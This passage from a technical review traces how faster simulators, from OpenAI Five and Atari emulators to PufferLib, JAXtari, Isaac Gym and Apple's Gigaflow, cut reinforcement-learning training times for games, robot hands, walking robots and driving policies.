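| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

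The conditions varied, and some matches used heroes fixed in advance. The choice of heroes could decide a match. On 5 August the audience picked a deliberately bad line-up for the agent in the third game. The agent lost, having estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began (OpenAI, 2018).

OpenAI attributes the turnaround after August to eight times more training compute. That is plausible, but OpenAI also enlarged the recurrent layer three days after the defeats at The International and made many smaller changes later, so the record does not show how much of the improvement came from longer training.

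After the championship, the team opened the agent to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it at least once. The wins include 3,140 games that human players abandoned. Excluding those, the agent won 99% of the remaining games.

OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2. It could use 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules bought its items and chose which abilities to improve. It is unclear whether the same method would have mastered the whole game. In a small test, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But after several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the new ones had reached only about the 95th percentile of human players and were not improving fast enough to be ready for the championship. OpenAI suspected that the network was too small, that the choice of training opponents needed work, or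 that the new heroes needed more practice, but did not have time to find out which.

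## Arcade games: from days of training to seconds

OpenAI trained on the original Dota 2 because rewriting a game that size was impractical. Arcade games are small enough to rewrite, and they are the most widely used test of reinforcement learning algorithms. For years researchers dealt with the slow originals by adding machines, and then by designing algorithms that needed less practice. Faster versions of the games have since greatly reduced the time that much of this practice takes.

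### Atari's frame budgets

Most of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a 2013 software package that emulates the Atari 2600 games console. Researchers usually report results on 57 of its games, scaling each score so that a random player gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. An agent that scores above 100% counts as "human-level". Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) caution in *Agent57* that the testers' scores may be well below what people can achieve.

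The Atari console draws 60 frames per second, and agents normally act on every fourth frame. The usual training budget is 200 million frames, or 50 million steps, which is about 39 days of non-stop play. Some agents have trained on far more. In its main comparison, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) lists results at 200 million frames beside others at 1 billion, 20 billion and 90 billion.

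The larger budgets became possible when researchers ran many copies of a game at once. In R2D2 (2018), many programs called actors each play their own copy and send their experience to a central store, from which a separate learner trains the network. R2D2 beat the human testers on 52 games. MuZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, beat them on 51. In the remaining games, these agents often learned nothing. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! may require hundreds of actions before the first reward, and Skiing penalises missed gates only at the end of the run.

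Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human testers on all 57 games. It trains 32 versions of the policy, ranging from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and gives the exploratory ones an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It practices more with the versions that have scored best recently. The slowest game to learn took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play.

Two years later, Kapturowski and colleagues beat the testers on every game within 390 million frames with MEME, a modified Agent57. MEME uses each piece of experience to train all 32 versions of the policy, whereas Agent57 trains only the version that collected it. MEME also reuses stored experience more often and has a deeper network. Such changes tend to make training unstable, so the team added safeguards. For example, MEME skips an update that would move the network's estimate of an action's value further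 from an older copy's estimate when the two are already far apart. To beat the testers, MEME needed 9 times fewer frames than Agent57 on Road Runner and 721 times fewer on Skiing, with a median of 35 times fewer across the games.

Other researchers work with a far smaller budget, Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 steps, or less than two hours of play. Kapturowski and colleagues argue that this limit encourages work on games where exploration is easy and probably rules out meaningful learning on games where it is hard.

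The time these budgets take depends on the training software. Suarez reports that PufferLib trains on the original Atari games at up to 30,000 steps per second, about 30 times faster than CleanRL, a popular set of simple implementations. At those two speeds, the budgets take the following amounts of time.

| Budget | Frames | Environment steps | Time at 1,000 steps/s | Time at 30,000 steps/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
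| Atari 100k | 400,000 | 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Customary budget | 200 million | 50 million | 14 hours | 28 minutes |
| MEME, slowest game | 390 million | 97.5 million | 27 hours | 54 minutes |
| Agent57, slowest game | 78 billion | 19.5 billion | 226 days | 7.5 days |

These times are for a simple PPO agent. Agent57 and MEME do much more computation per step, so they would take longer on the same hardware.

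### Games rewritten in C

Suarez and other contributors wrote PufferLib's own games from scratch, without the Atari emulator, in C, a low-level language that compiles to fast machine code. The games run on ordinary processors. PufferLib's Breakout needs little more than a paddle, a ball and a list of bricks. The games in PufferLib 2.0 reach a million steps per second on a single processor core, while the emulated Atari Breakout runs at about 1,200.

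The games are fast partly because each one writes its observations directly into the memory that the training program reads, which avoids copying them. Suarez argues that C games are also much easier to write than GPU games. His evidence is that independent contributors, many of them new to reinforcement learning, wrote about half of the 20,000 lines of code.

PufferLib uses asynchronous sampling to run most of the remaining simulation while the GPU chooses actions. Usually, the program advances all copies of the game, waits for the slowest one, and then leaves the CPU idle while the GPU chooses the next actions. PufferLib runs more copies than the network handles at a time. If the network takes N observations at a time and 2N copies are running, the CPU can advance one half while the GPU chooses actions for the other. With many more than 2N copies, the network takes observations from the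 first N to finish, so a slow copy no longer delays the rest.

This matters most for complicated games, where some steps take much longer than others. *PufferLib 3.0*, a collection of posts from Suarez's company PufferAI, includes a rule of thumb for 24 processes that wait for one another. If step times vary by 10%, waiting adds about 20% to the running time, and if they vary by 100%, it adds about 300%. With asynchronous sampling, according to the same posts, simulation adds about 10 seconds to a billion steps of training, instead of about 17 minutes.

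### Games rewritten for the GPU

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) runs Atari games on the GPU. CuLE (2020) had already put an Atari emulator there, but it depends on outdated software and the JAXtari team could not get it to run. They instead rewrote 45 games by hand in JAX, a Python library that compiles array operations for GPUs. As in other batched simulators, the state of every copy of a game stays in GPU memory.

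The rewrite also separates a game's rules from its graphics. The emulator has to draw every frame, but JAXtari draws only the frames the agent will see, usually one in four, and draws them at the 84 × 84 pixels the network uses. It can also skip drawing and give the network a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, which lets about four times as many copies of the game fit in memory.

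JAXtari ran each of the 15 games chosen for testing at a million or more steps per second on an A100. The fastest CPU systems for the original games, ALE-VectorEnv and EnvPool, reached at most 360,000 and 280,000 steps per second on a machine with 128 processor cores. Simple games such as Pong exceeded 100 million steps per second when JAXtari did not render them.

A rewritten game may differ from the original in small ways that an agent can exploit. To find such differences, the team had one language model compile a specification of each game from its manual and documentation, and a second compare the game's code with that specification. People then played both versions side by side. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes, the second model flagged a rule in the code that the manual did not mention. Once the igloo is complete, reversing the ice no longer removes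 a block. The original game has the same rule.

Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO on both versions. The learning curves had similar shapes, and final scores were of the same order of magnitude. This is a loose match, so JAXtari scores are not a reliable substitute for ALE scores. The team does not present JAXtari as a drop-in replacement, and it does not yet cover all 57 standard games.

### What 100 million steps achieve

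With JAXtari, PPO agents that learned from pixels trained for 100 million steps (400 million frames) in 32 minutes on average, using 2,048 copies of the game on one A100. Agents that received object positions took 8 minutes on average, with 8,192 copies.

At a million steps per second, simulating 100 million steps takes less than two minutes, so most of the 32 minutes was probably spent on network computation. Delfosse and colleagues kept each minibatch at the original 256 steps when they increased the number of game copies. If they also kept the original four passes over each batch, a run made about 1.6 million updates. Even the fastest CPU system, at 360,000 steps per second, would simulate the 100 million steps in under five minutes. Most of the gain over the older multi-hour runs may therefore come from replacing a poorly optimised training program, with a smaller part from running the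 games on a GPU.

The extra practice helped on some games. In Seaquest, a submarine shooting game, PPO passed 150,000 points after 43 minutes of training, and its games ended only when they reached the limit of 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. On many other games, scores levelled off well before 100 million steps.

MEME needed about the same number of steps, 97.5 million, to beat the human testers on all 57 games. PPO on JAXtari collects that many steps in half an hour, yet Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing remain as hard for it as they are on the original emulator. Delfosse and colleagues suggest trying up to a billion steps on the hardest games, which now looks feasible on a single GPU. It is unclear whether PPO would find the rare rewards in Montezuma's Revenge with ten times as many steps. R2D2 and MuZero had not solved the hardest games even at large scale.

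Agents can also reach high scores with narrow skills. Delfosse and colleagues changed the games after training, for example by altering colours or removing enemies, and tested the agents without further training. Most of the agents did worse, even when the change made the game easier.

### PufferLib's speed from version to version

PufferAI's self-reported training speeds have risen with almost every release. They account for the network's computation as well as the game's.

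| Version | Training steps per second on one GPU | Network size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 300,000 to 1.2 million | 150,000 to 1 million |
| 3.0, arcade games | 2 to 4 million | about 150,000 |
| 3.0, Neural MMO (an online role-playing game with many agents) | 500,000 to 1 million | 2 to 3 million |
| After 3.0 | up to 20 million | not stated |

The last figure comes from an undated post by Suarez, reproduced in Backlist's *Reward eng should be the last resort in RL*. Some of the growth comes from newer hardware, since version 2.0 ran on an RTX 4090 graphics card and the 3.0 record on an RTX 5090.

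These speeds depend on very small networks. PufferAI describes its products as "tiny, super-human models". OpenAI Five's network had 159 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as PufferLib's arcade networks. With the same arithmetic per second as the Neural MMO runs, a network of that size would train at roughly 10,000 steps per second on one card, and a faster game would make almost no difference. The larger simulators built on PufferLib are also slower. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng et al., 2025) reports 300,000 steps per second for a driving simulator.

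Suarez advises using a small network and more steps whenever the simulator is fast. This agrees with Hilton and colleagues' formula, in which a simulator that needs less compute usually makes a smaller network the better choice. However, a network of 150,000 parameters may still be too small for harder games.

In version 5.0, PufferAI rewrote the whole training program in about 10,000 lines of C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. The program reserves all its memory at the start. It also records the sequence of GPU operations once and replays it, which reduces the launch overhead that slows small GPU jobs. The new version replaces the older kind of recurrent layer with a simpler one that can process many time steps in parallel.

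The documentation for PufferLib 5.0 includes a test that trains a Breakout policy in under a second on an RTX 5090, but gives no score for it. The test seems to run the game on the GPU as well, although PufferLib had previously favoured CPU games. With the earlier version 3.0, Suarez reports solving PufferLib's Pong in 3 to 5 seconds and its Breakout, which has a maximum score of 864, in 20 to 30 seconds. Most of the other games took 1 to 10 minutes.

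These times are not directly comparable with Atari results because the games are new versions and the small networks do not process screen images. Version 5.0 dropped support for the original Atari games, along with other outside environments that PufferAI considered too slow. PufferAI plans to reconnect Atari later.

Speed also allows much longer runs. Suarez's largest experiment with version 3.0 trained an agent on Neural MMO for 640 billion steps, roughly 33 times as many as Agent57 needed on its slowest game. The run took 80 hours on six RTX 4090 cards, at about 370,000 steps per second per card.

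### Thousands of short runs

PufferAI uses speed mainly to repeat experiments. Reinforcement learning is very sensitive to its settings, such as the learning rate and how far ahead the agent looks for rewards. Suarez complains that papers present a new algorithm as 20% better than an old one when the settings alone can change the result threefold. A fair comparison has to tune both algorithms, which can take hundreds of runs.

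At 1,000 steps per second, tuning one game with 200 runs of the customary Atari budget would take about 116 days. If each run takes 30 seconds, 200 runs take less than two hours. The documentation for version 5.0 calls the sweep, a series of runs with different settings, the basic unit of compute.

PufferLib chooses the settings with Protein, a modified version of CARBS, which is a search method from the AI company Imbue. Both methods take into account how much compute each run uses, whereas a search for the best score alone tends to favour long runs. CARBS keeps track of the runs that no other run beats on both score and compute (the Pareto frontier), and looks for settings likely to score above this frontier for a given amount of compute.

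PufferAI found that a run that did well by luck could distort CARBS's estimate of the frontier, and the only remedy was to use a fifth of all runs to repeat old settings. Even when CARBS's predictions were good, the search became random if it predicted that no settings would beat the frontier, because it then rated every candidate as equally worthless.

Protein drops the model of the frontier. It generates candidate settings by varying those of the runs on the frontier, then uses two statistical models, trained on all past runs, to predict each candidate's score and cost. Both predictions are scaled, with costs on a logarithmic scale on which the most expensive frontier run so far is at 1. Before each new run, Protein draws a random target cost between 0 and 1.25 and picks the candidate with the highest value of

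predicted score × (1 − |target cost − predicted cost|)

Suppose one candidate has a predicted score of 0.9 and a cost of 1, and another has a score of 0.6 and a cost of 0.3. If the target is 0.3, the first gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the second gets 0.6, so Protein tries the shorter run. If the target is 1.1, they get 0.81 and 0.12, and it tries the longer one. Because the target is random, the experiments include both short and long runs. One target in five is above 1, which moves the search towards runs longer than any on the frontier. If the frontier spans a tenfold range of costs, the highest target is nearly 80% above the current maximum.

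PufferAI tested the method on three simple artificial problems, each with one setting to tune and a score that depended only on how much compute a run used. Two of the problems had 20% noise in the compute figures. Random search failed because it never tried runs that used a lot of compute. A genetic search without the two models sometimes got stuck, while Protein solved all three.

Breakout is a more realistic example, though it does not isolate Protein's contribution. For version 3.0, PufferAI replaced the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, with a newer one called Muon. At first this made little difference, and a researcher who could do only a few runs would probably have concluded that Muon was useless. After full sweeps had retuned the other settings, training solved Breakout about 30% faster. The settings found for Breakout also worked on nearly all of PufferLib's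 other games, whereas previously each game had needed its own sweep of about 200 runs.

Protein usually measures the resources a run uses in wall-clock time, so the best settings it finds suit the simulator it was tuned on. Suarez recommends one pass over each rollout batch when the game is fast and three or four when it is slow. Settings tuned on a C version of Breakout may therefore work poorly on a robot simulator that runs a thousand times slower.

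### Efficient learning or cheap samples

Sample efficiency matters most when an agent has to learn in the real world, which is one reason researchers have worked on it so much. Kapturowski and colleagues justify MEME partly by pointing out that time and cost limit how much data many real tasks can provide.

Suarez thinks research has sacrificed too much to learn more from each step. Algorithms that do so usually need more computation, and slow environments make every experiment longer. Academic groups with small budgets then run too few experiments to tell a better algorithm from a lucky choice of settings. He avoids work that introduces slow environments or expensive training without a very good reason, and suggests rerunning old studies on faster games with many more experiments. Most robots and cars now train in simulators, so their developers may not need algorithms designed for scarce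 data.

His example is PPO's repeated passes over each batch, which he calls a "sample efficiency hack" with little purpose when new data takes almost no compute to generate. The JAXtari runs probably illustrate this. If the network took most of the 32 minutes, a single pass over each batch could cut the learning time by up to three quarters. A single pass might also need more steps to reach the same score, but Delfosse and colleagues did not test this.

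Some simulators are hard to speed up. Dota 2 was one, and the surgical simulator's soft-object task is slow even on a GPU. With a large policy network, every extra step also takes a lot of compute, so an algorithm that learns from half as many steps saves money even if the simulator costs nothing to run, as long as it does less than twice as much learning per step.

MEME also shows that better algorithms can do more than save time. In Skiing, Agent57 needed 721 times as many frames as MEME, and PPO still struggles with the same amount of practice in a fast simulator. Similarly, PufferAI's 3.0 training program solved problems that its predecessor could not solve in a sweep of 200 runs, partly because it learned more from the most informative parts of its experience. Suarez would reply that fast games made it possible to find and test those improvements, which seems right for games that fit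 in a few thousand lines of C.

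## Robot hands and legs: from server clusters to one graphics card

Unlike a policy for an arcade game, a robot policy has to work on a physical machine that the simulator only approximates. Robotics researchers therefore use much of the data from faster simulators to train policies that tolerate the simulators' errors. They solved two tasks, turning an object in a robot hand and walking, first on server clusters and a few years later on single GPUs.

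### OpenAI's block

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how OpenAI trained a policy to control the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints. The policy had to turn a block lying on the hand's palm to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations in a row.

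The policy was a recurrent network. About 12 times a second it received the positions of the fingertips and the block, and chose how far to move each joint. Training used the same software as OpenAI Five. The simulator, MuJoCo, ran on 384 machines with 16 CPU cores each, and a separate machine with eight GPUs did the learning. The system produced about two years of simulated practice per hour, or roughly 210,000 steps per second. Each core ran about 34 steps per second, which is less than three times real speed.

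The cluster reached 20 rotations in a row about 5.5 times faster than a setup with an eighth of the hardware. Doubling the cluster to 16 GPUs and 12,288 cores made training to 40 rotations about 1.8 times faster, and still larger setups brought diminishing returns. Training scaled less well in the Dota 2 tests, where eight times as many machines made it only about 2.5 times faster.

### Why randomised physics needs so much practice

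The simulated hand differs from the real one in many ways. Tendons move the real fingers, but the simulator applies a turning force directly at each joint. It also treats the fingertips as rigid, although the real ones give slightly under pressure.

Andrychowicz and colleagues dealt with these differences by varying the simulated physics at random, a method called domain randomisation. At the start of each simulated episode, the program drew new values for the weights of the block and finger parts (50% to 150% of the original values), friction (70% to 130%) and joint damping (30% to 300%). It also added noise to the observations, delayed actions, pushed the block at random and occasionally froze a position reading, as happens when real motion-capture cameras lose a marker. A policy that copes with all these variations is more likely to work on the real hand.

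The physics stays the same throughout an episode, so a policy with memory can adapt to it. After the policy had handled a block for five seconds, its memory held enough information to tell in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, the policy with memory completed a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with 3.5 for a policy without memory.

This tolerance takes a great deal of training. Without randomisation, learning to rotate the block took about 3 years of simulated experience (roughly 1 billion environment steps), or 1.5 hours on the cluster. Reaching the same performance with full randomisation took about 100 years (roughly 38 billion steps), or 50 hours. The simulator would have had to run 33 times faster to offset the extra training time.

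Tests on the real hand show why OpenAI randomised the simulation anyway. The policy trained without randomisation completed a median of 0 rotations, compared with 13 for the one trained with full randomisation. When only one type of randomisation was left out, the median was 2 without randomised physics, 2 without delays, random pushes and similar effects, and 8.5 without observation noise. Each figure comes from only ten trials, and results varied widely (from 1 to 50 rotations for the best policy), so the difference between 13 and 8.5 may be due to chance. The difference between 13 and 0 probably is not, since the policy trained without randomisation never completed more than 6 rotations.

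### The Rubik's cube and automatic randomisation

In 2018, people chose the range for each physical property by hand and adjusted it after tests on the robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) replaced this with automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges as the policy improves.

Each property starts with a single value, based on measurements of the robot. During training, the program regularly picks one property, sets it to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random from theirs, and measures how well the policy does. After enough of these tests, it widens the range if the average result is above an upper threshold and narrows it if the average is below a lower one. This keeps the task difficult however long training lasts. Policies also learn faster this way than with wide ranges from the start, since those trained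 from scratch with fixed ranges learned more slowly the wider the ranges were.

Akkaya and colleagues measure the amount of randomisation by averaging the logarithms of all the range widths. On this scale, an increase of 0.7 means the typical range has doubled in width. They first tested the method on the block.

| Training method | Training time | Amount of randomisation | Median rotations, simulation | Median rotations, real hand |
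|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 13.8 days | −0.35 | 50 | 1 |
| Automatic | 0.6 days | −0.88 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Automatic | 4.4 days | −0.14 | 50 | 2 |
| Automatic | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 50 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, larger and longer run | not stated | 0.39 | 50 | 42 |

After 4.4 days, the policy's median score was 50 in simulation, the maximum, but 2 on the real hand. Further training with wider ranges raised the median on the real hand to 42. A researcher who looked only at the simulated score could have stopped the run more than nine days too early.

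OpenAI changed both the robot and its simulation between the earlier result of 13 and the figure of 1 for hand-set ranges, so the two do not conflict. When the team ran the 2018 policy again on the new setup, its median fell from 13 to 2. Results on physical hands from different years or laboratories are therefore hard to compare.

The Rubik's cube is harder to manipulate, and the simulated cube has 66 degrees of freedom. An ordinary solver program chose the moves, and the policy learned only to carry them out, by turning the top face or rolling the cube to bring another face to the top. Training ran for several months on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 CPU cores each. It used about 13,000 years of simulated practice, or roughly 5 trillion steps.

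In ten trials with a scramble that required 43 such manipulations, the best policy completed at least half of them six times and all of them twice. The cube in these trials had built-in sensors that measured its face angles. When the system had to estimate these angles from camera images, it got halfway twice and never finished. A policy trained for two weeks on a quarter of the hardware completed a median of 3 manipulations. Most of the ability came from the months of additional training, during which the team also improved the simulation and the network.

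### The same task on one GPU

Nvidia's Isaac Gym is a batched simulator that can give each copy of the robot different physical properties. In *Isaac Gym*, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) used the simulator to rebuild OpenAI's block task with the same kind of randomisation and limited observations. On a single A100, a policy without memory averaged 20 rotations in a row after about an hour, and a policy with memory averaged 37 after about six hours. The researchers put OpenAI's times for the same results at 30 and 17 hours, respectively. The six-hour run used 6 GPU-hours, whereas 17 hours on OpenAI's cluster amounts to 136 GPU-hours on an older type of GPU and about 104,000 CPU core-hours.

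The faster simulator explains only part of this. Isaac Gym simulated the Shadow hand at up to 150,000 steps per second, in a version of the task that needs less physics per step. At that speed, six hours of training is about 3.2 billion steps. The policy acted 20 times per simulated second, so it had at most about five years of practice, while OpenAI's cluster produced about 34 years in 17 hours. The Isaac Gym policy therefore reached the same score with at most about a seventh of the practice.

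There are several possible reasons. Isaac Gym uses a different physics engine, which may make the block easier to handle. Its policy also acted 20 times a second, compared with about 12 for OpenAI's, and the learning settings differed. Luck may have played a part, because OpenAI reported a single run, and the best Isaac Gym run with memory took only 2.5 hours.

| | OpenAI, block (2018) | OpenAI, Rubik's cube (2019) | Isaac Gym, block (2021) |
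|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 6,144 CPU cores, 8 GPUs | 29,440 CPU cores, 64 GPUs | 1 GPU |
| Training time | 50 hours | several months | 6 hours |
| Simulated practice | 100 years | 13,000 years | at most 5 years |
| Average rotations in simulation | 43 | different task | 37 |
| Result on the real hand | median of 13 rotations | 2 of 10 full scrambles | none reported |

The last row shows the main weakness of the comparison. Makoviychuk and colleagues ran policies on a real four-legged robot and a real three-fingered robot, but not on the Shadow hand, so the comparison cannot show whether five years of practice in Isaac Gym would have prepared a policy for the real hand as well as OpenAI's 100 years did.

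In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) later transferred a policy from Isaac Gym to a real hand, showing that in-hand skills learned on a GPU simulator can work on hardware. They trained the policy to turn a cube under widely varying physical conditions, and trained a separate network to estimate the cube's position and orientation. They used the Allegro Hand, for which the policy controls 16 joints instead of the 20 in OpenAI's experiment, so the project was not a repeat of that work.

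Researchers now use the DeXtreme task as a benchmark. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) tests a way of guiding exploration with human hand postures. It compares methods over five random seeds, training each for 2 billion frames with automatic randomisation. If a frame is one action and the hand acts 20 times a second, each run amounts to about three years of practice. The best method averaged 12.3 consecutive successes in simulation.

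### Walking in minutes

Training for walking also moved to a single GPU, and training times fell further. With one GPU and one CPU core, Liang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run in about 16 minutes, simulating 512 copies at once. Earlier projects took 10 minutes on 1,440 CPU cores, 21 minutes on 48 cores, or four hours on 32 cores and a GPU. The comparison is loose because each project defined running differently and the earlier ones used a simpler humanoid, with 17 motorised joints instead of 21.

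Isaac Gym reached the same running performance in under four minutes on a newer GPU. It also took less than two minutes to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a large dog, to follow speed commands on flat ground.

Training for rough ground took longer, but still under 20 minutes with 4,096 copies on one workstation GPU, and the real robot then walked using the trained policy. Nikita Rudin, one of the Isaac Gym team, and colleagues described the method in *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (2021). The simulator varied the friction of the ground, added noise to the observations and pushed the robots at random. A separate network imitated the real motors, which are hard to describe with equations.

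The robots began on easy slopes, stairs and obstacles, and moved to harder ones after mastering them. Generating new terrain during training would have been slow, so the team built one large landscape that contained every type and level of difficulty. The simulator could then give a robot harder ground just by moving it to another part of the landscape. As in automatic randomisation, the task got harder only as fast as the policy improved.

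Makoviychuk and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded human movements, including a spin-kick. A second network learns to tell the recordings from the simulated movements, and the policy earns more reward the harder its movements are to tell from the recordings. Training needed about 39 million steps, which took 6 minutes with 4,096 copies. An earlier version of the method needed about 30 hours on 16 CPU cores to simulate a similar number of steps.

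The shortest training times in recent work come from simplifying the problem. *FlashNav* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) takes 30 to 50 seconds on one RTX 5090 to train policies that steer a robot to a goal without hitting anything. The policy chooses only a speed and a direction, and a separate controller moves the legs or wheels, so the simulator doesn't need to model the physics of legs or contact. It moves the robot's outline across a flat map, computes the robot's distance-sensor readings and checks for collisions.

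The training loop ran at about 9,000 steps per second, far below Isaac Gym's rates, but the policies needed only 260,000 to 430,000 steps. Wang and colleagues ran them on a wheeled robot, a four-legged one, a humanoid and an irregularly shaped one. Each robot reached its goal in all five trials in a room with fixed obstacles. This is a small test, and the result applies to steering, not to walking.

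### Where more copies stop helping

Training on Isaac Gym gets faster with more simulated copies of the robot, up to a point. For the humanoid, going from 256 copies to 4,096 cut the time to reach the top score from about 2.7 hours to 17 minutes. With more than 4,096, training took longer again and the robots walked worse. A simple four-legged robot called Ant stopped benefiting from more copies at 8,192. The hand was still benefiting at about that number, and its training time fell from 14 hours with 256 copies to about one hour with 16,384.

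One cause is that the rollouts become too short. These tests kept the rollout batch the same size, so doubling the number of copies halved the number of steps from each. With 8,192 copies, each humanoid contributed 16 steps, or about a quarter of a second of movement. PPO uses the actual rewards from that stretch, but beyond it relies on a second network, whose estimates of later rewards are poor early in training. Doubling the rollout length let the humanoid learn to walk even with 16,384 copies.

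That test also doubled the batch, so it does not isolate the effect of rollout length. With 16,384 copies, each copy contributed 16 steps, the same number that had produced poor walking with 8,192 copies and half the batch. Batch size therefore probably mattered too.

Short rollouts also make it harder to train robots that must keep some total, such as the number of collisions in an episode, below a limit. Many updates happen before any copy has finished an episode, so no up-to-date total is available. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) solves this with staggered starts like those in the block-stacking experiments.

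Lim and Yoo's method divides the simulated copies into groups that are at different points in the episode. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and a rollout 20, 50 groups together cover the whole episode. The algorithm averages the cost within each group over its 20 steps and adds up the 50 averages to estimate the total. The estimate is flawed because older versions of the policy brought each group to its starting point, so the method trains another network to correct for this and adds a safety margin to the cost limit. The robots performed about as well as with ordinary training, in much less time.

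The GPU is another limit. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GMI-DRL*, measured training speed for Isaac Gym tasks on a server with eight A100s. As the number of copies grew, throughput and GPU use first rose and then fell. The peak for ANYmal was at 16,384 copies. Past that point, simulation and the neural networks competed for the same parts of the chip. Splitting each GPU into smaller virtual ones and distributing the work between them raised throughput by up to 2.34 times.

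Amdahl's law also limits the gain. In the FlashNav tests, going from 64 to 1,024 copies made the simulator alone 3.9 to 8.2 times faster, but it made a full training run for the wheeled robot only 1.69 times faster. Training ran at 72% of the simulator's speed with 64 copies and at 31% with 1,024.

Contact between objects slows the physics simulation. In Isaac Gym, Ant reached 700,000 steps per second, the humanoid 200,000 and the hand with its cube 150,000. The hand has about as many motorised joints as the humanoid, but its fingers constantly touch and release the cube. At every contact, the simulator has to compute forces that keep the objects from passing through each other, and each force affects the others. According to MuJoCo's documentation, its newer GPU version handles many contacts better than the older one.

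More GPUs help mainly on tasks that need a lot of practice. When Liang and colleagues trained the humanoid to run straight ahead, they gained little from using more than four GPUs. When it also had to change direction and get up after falling, training took about two hours on one GPU, 30 minutes on eight and 15 minutes on 16.

### The return of off-policy methods

PPO trained the hands and legs described above, and it suits simulators that generate new experience with very little compute. But off-policy methods, which researchers had valued mainly for needing few environment steps, have become popular again for training robots in fast simulators.

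These methods train a network called a critic on random samples of stored experience to predict how much reward will follow an action, then adjust the policy towards the actions that the critic rates highly. The critic learns partly from its own predictions, so its errors can compound. The risk is greater when the stored experience comes from a few robots and lacks variety. Thousands of simulated copies of the robot supply recent, varied experience and make it practical to train on large samples.

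The simulator can also keep running while an off-policy method learns. UniLab trained much faster this way with its simulator on the CPU. FlashNav, which runs everything on one GPU, saved only 7% of its total running time this way, probably because simulation and learning have to share that GPU.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues developed FastTD3 and FastSAC in 2025 by adapting two older off-policy algorithms to many copies of the simulation. Both came from work on humanoid robots, and the FastSAC paper presents walking policies that transfer to real humanoids after 15 minutes of training. Wang, Qian and colleagues compared the two with a newer related algorithm, FastDSAC, in FlashNav. The table shows how many seconds each took to reach a 100% success rate in training on an RTX 5090, averaged over ten runs.

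| Robot | FastTD3 | FastSAC | FastDSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot2 (wheels) | 47.9 | 31.7 | 16.8 |
| Go2 (four legs) | 60.1 | 28.0 | 21.0 |
| K1 (humanoid) | 56.4 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
| F-shaped robot (wheels) | 73.9 | 37.5 | 25.4 |

The choice of algorithm changed the training time by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.9, at least as much as the factor of 1.69 from running 16 times as many copies. Several of the researchers behind FlashNav also developed FastDSAC, so they may have known best how to tune it. The comparison did not include PPO, so it does not show that off-policy methods are faster than PPO for this task.

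Faster simulation has also led some researchers to switch from off-policy to on-policy methods. Policies for robots that explore unknown buildings often take as input a graph of reachable points that grows as the robot moves. Earlier projects trained these policies with SAC, an off-policy method, and built the graphs on CPUs, so they could run only 16 to 32 copies of the simulation and training took one to three days. *GGraph* (Rampuria, Garg and colleagues, 2026) moved the graphs to the GPU and trained with hundreds of copies. This cut training time by about a factor of ten and made on-policy training with PPO practical, because collecting a fresh batch for each update no longer took long.

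## Driving: billions of kilometres in a simplified world

Driving simulators avoid most of the contact physics that slows down robot simulators. A collision already counts as a failure, so the simulator has to detect it but does not have to compute what happens afterwards. Gigaflow, a batched driving simulator from Apple, uses this and several other simplifications. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a driving policy for about a trillion environment steps without any data from human drivers.

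### How Gigaflow gains its speed

Gigaflow runs 38,400 copies of a simulated road network on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each copy. Every 0.3 simulated seconds, each road user receives an observation and chooses an action. This counts as one environment step per road user, so a full copy produces 150 steps each time.

The simulator gives the policy lists of numbers rather than rendering camera images: the vehicle's own speed and position in its lane, the positions and speeds of up to 20 nearby road users, and points along the nearest lanes, road edges and stop lines. The roads never change during training, so Gigaflow computes the map part of these lists in advance for every metre of lane and looks it up when a vehicle gets there. To detect collisions and vehicles that leave the road, it divides the map into a grid and compares each vehicle only with objects in the same cells.

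The vehicle physics is also simple. The policy chooses from 12 actions, each of which changes the forward and sideways acceleration by a fixed amount. The simulator then moves the vehicle along an arc using a short formula. The world is flat, and height serves only to distinguish a bridge from the road beneath it.

In Gigaflow, one neural network controls every car, truck, bicycle and pedestrian, so the GPU can compute actions for all of them in one large batch. All of these road users supply training data, except a few that are deliberately erratic. To vary the traffic, Gigaflow gives each road user a random size and random reward weights, and includes them in the policy's input. A driver with a low penalty for running red lights behaves differently from one with a high penalty, and neither can observe the other's settings. Like domain randomisation in robotics, this forces the policy to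 cope with variety.

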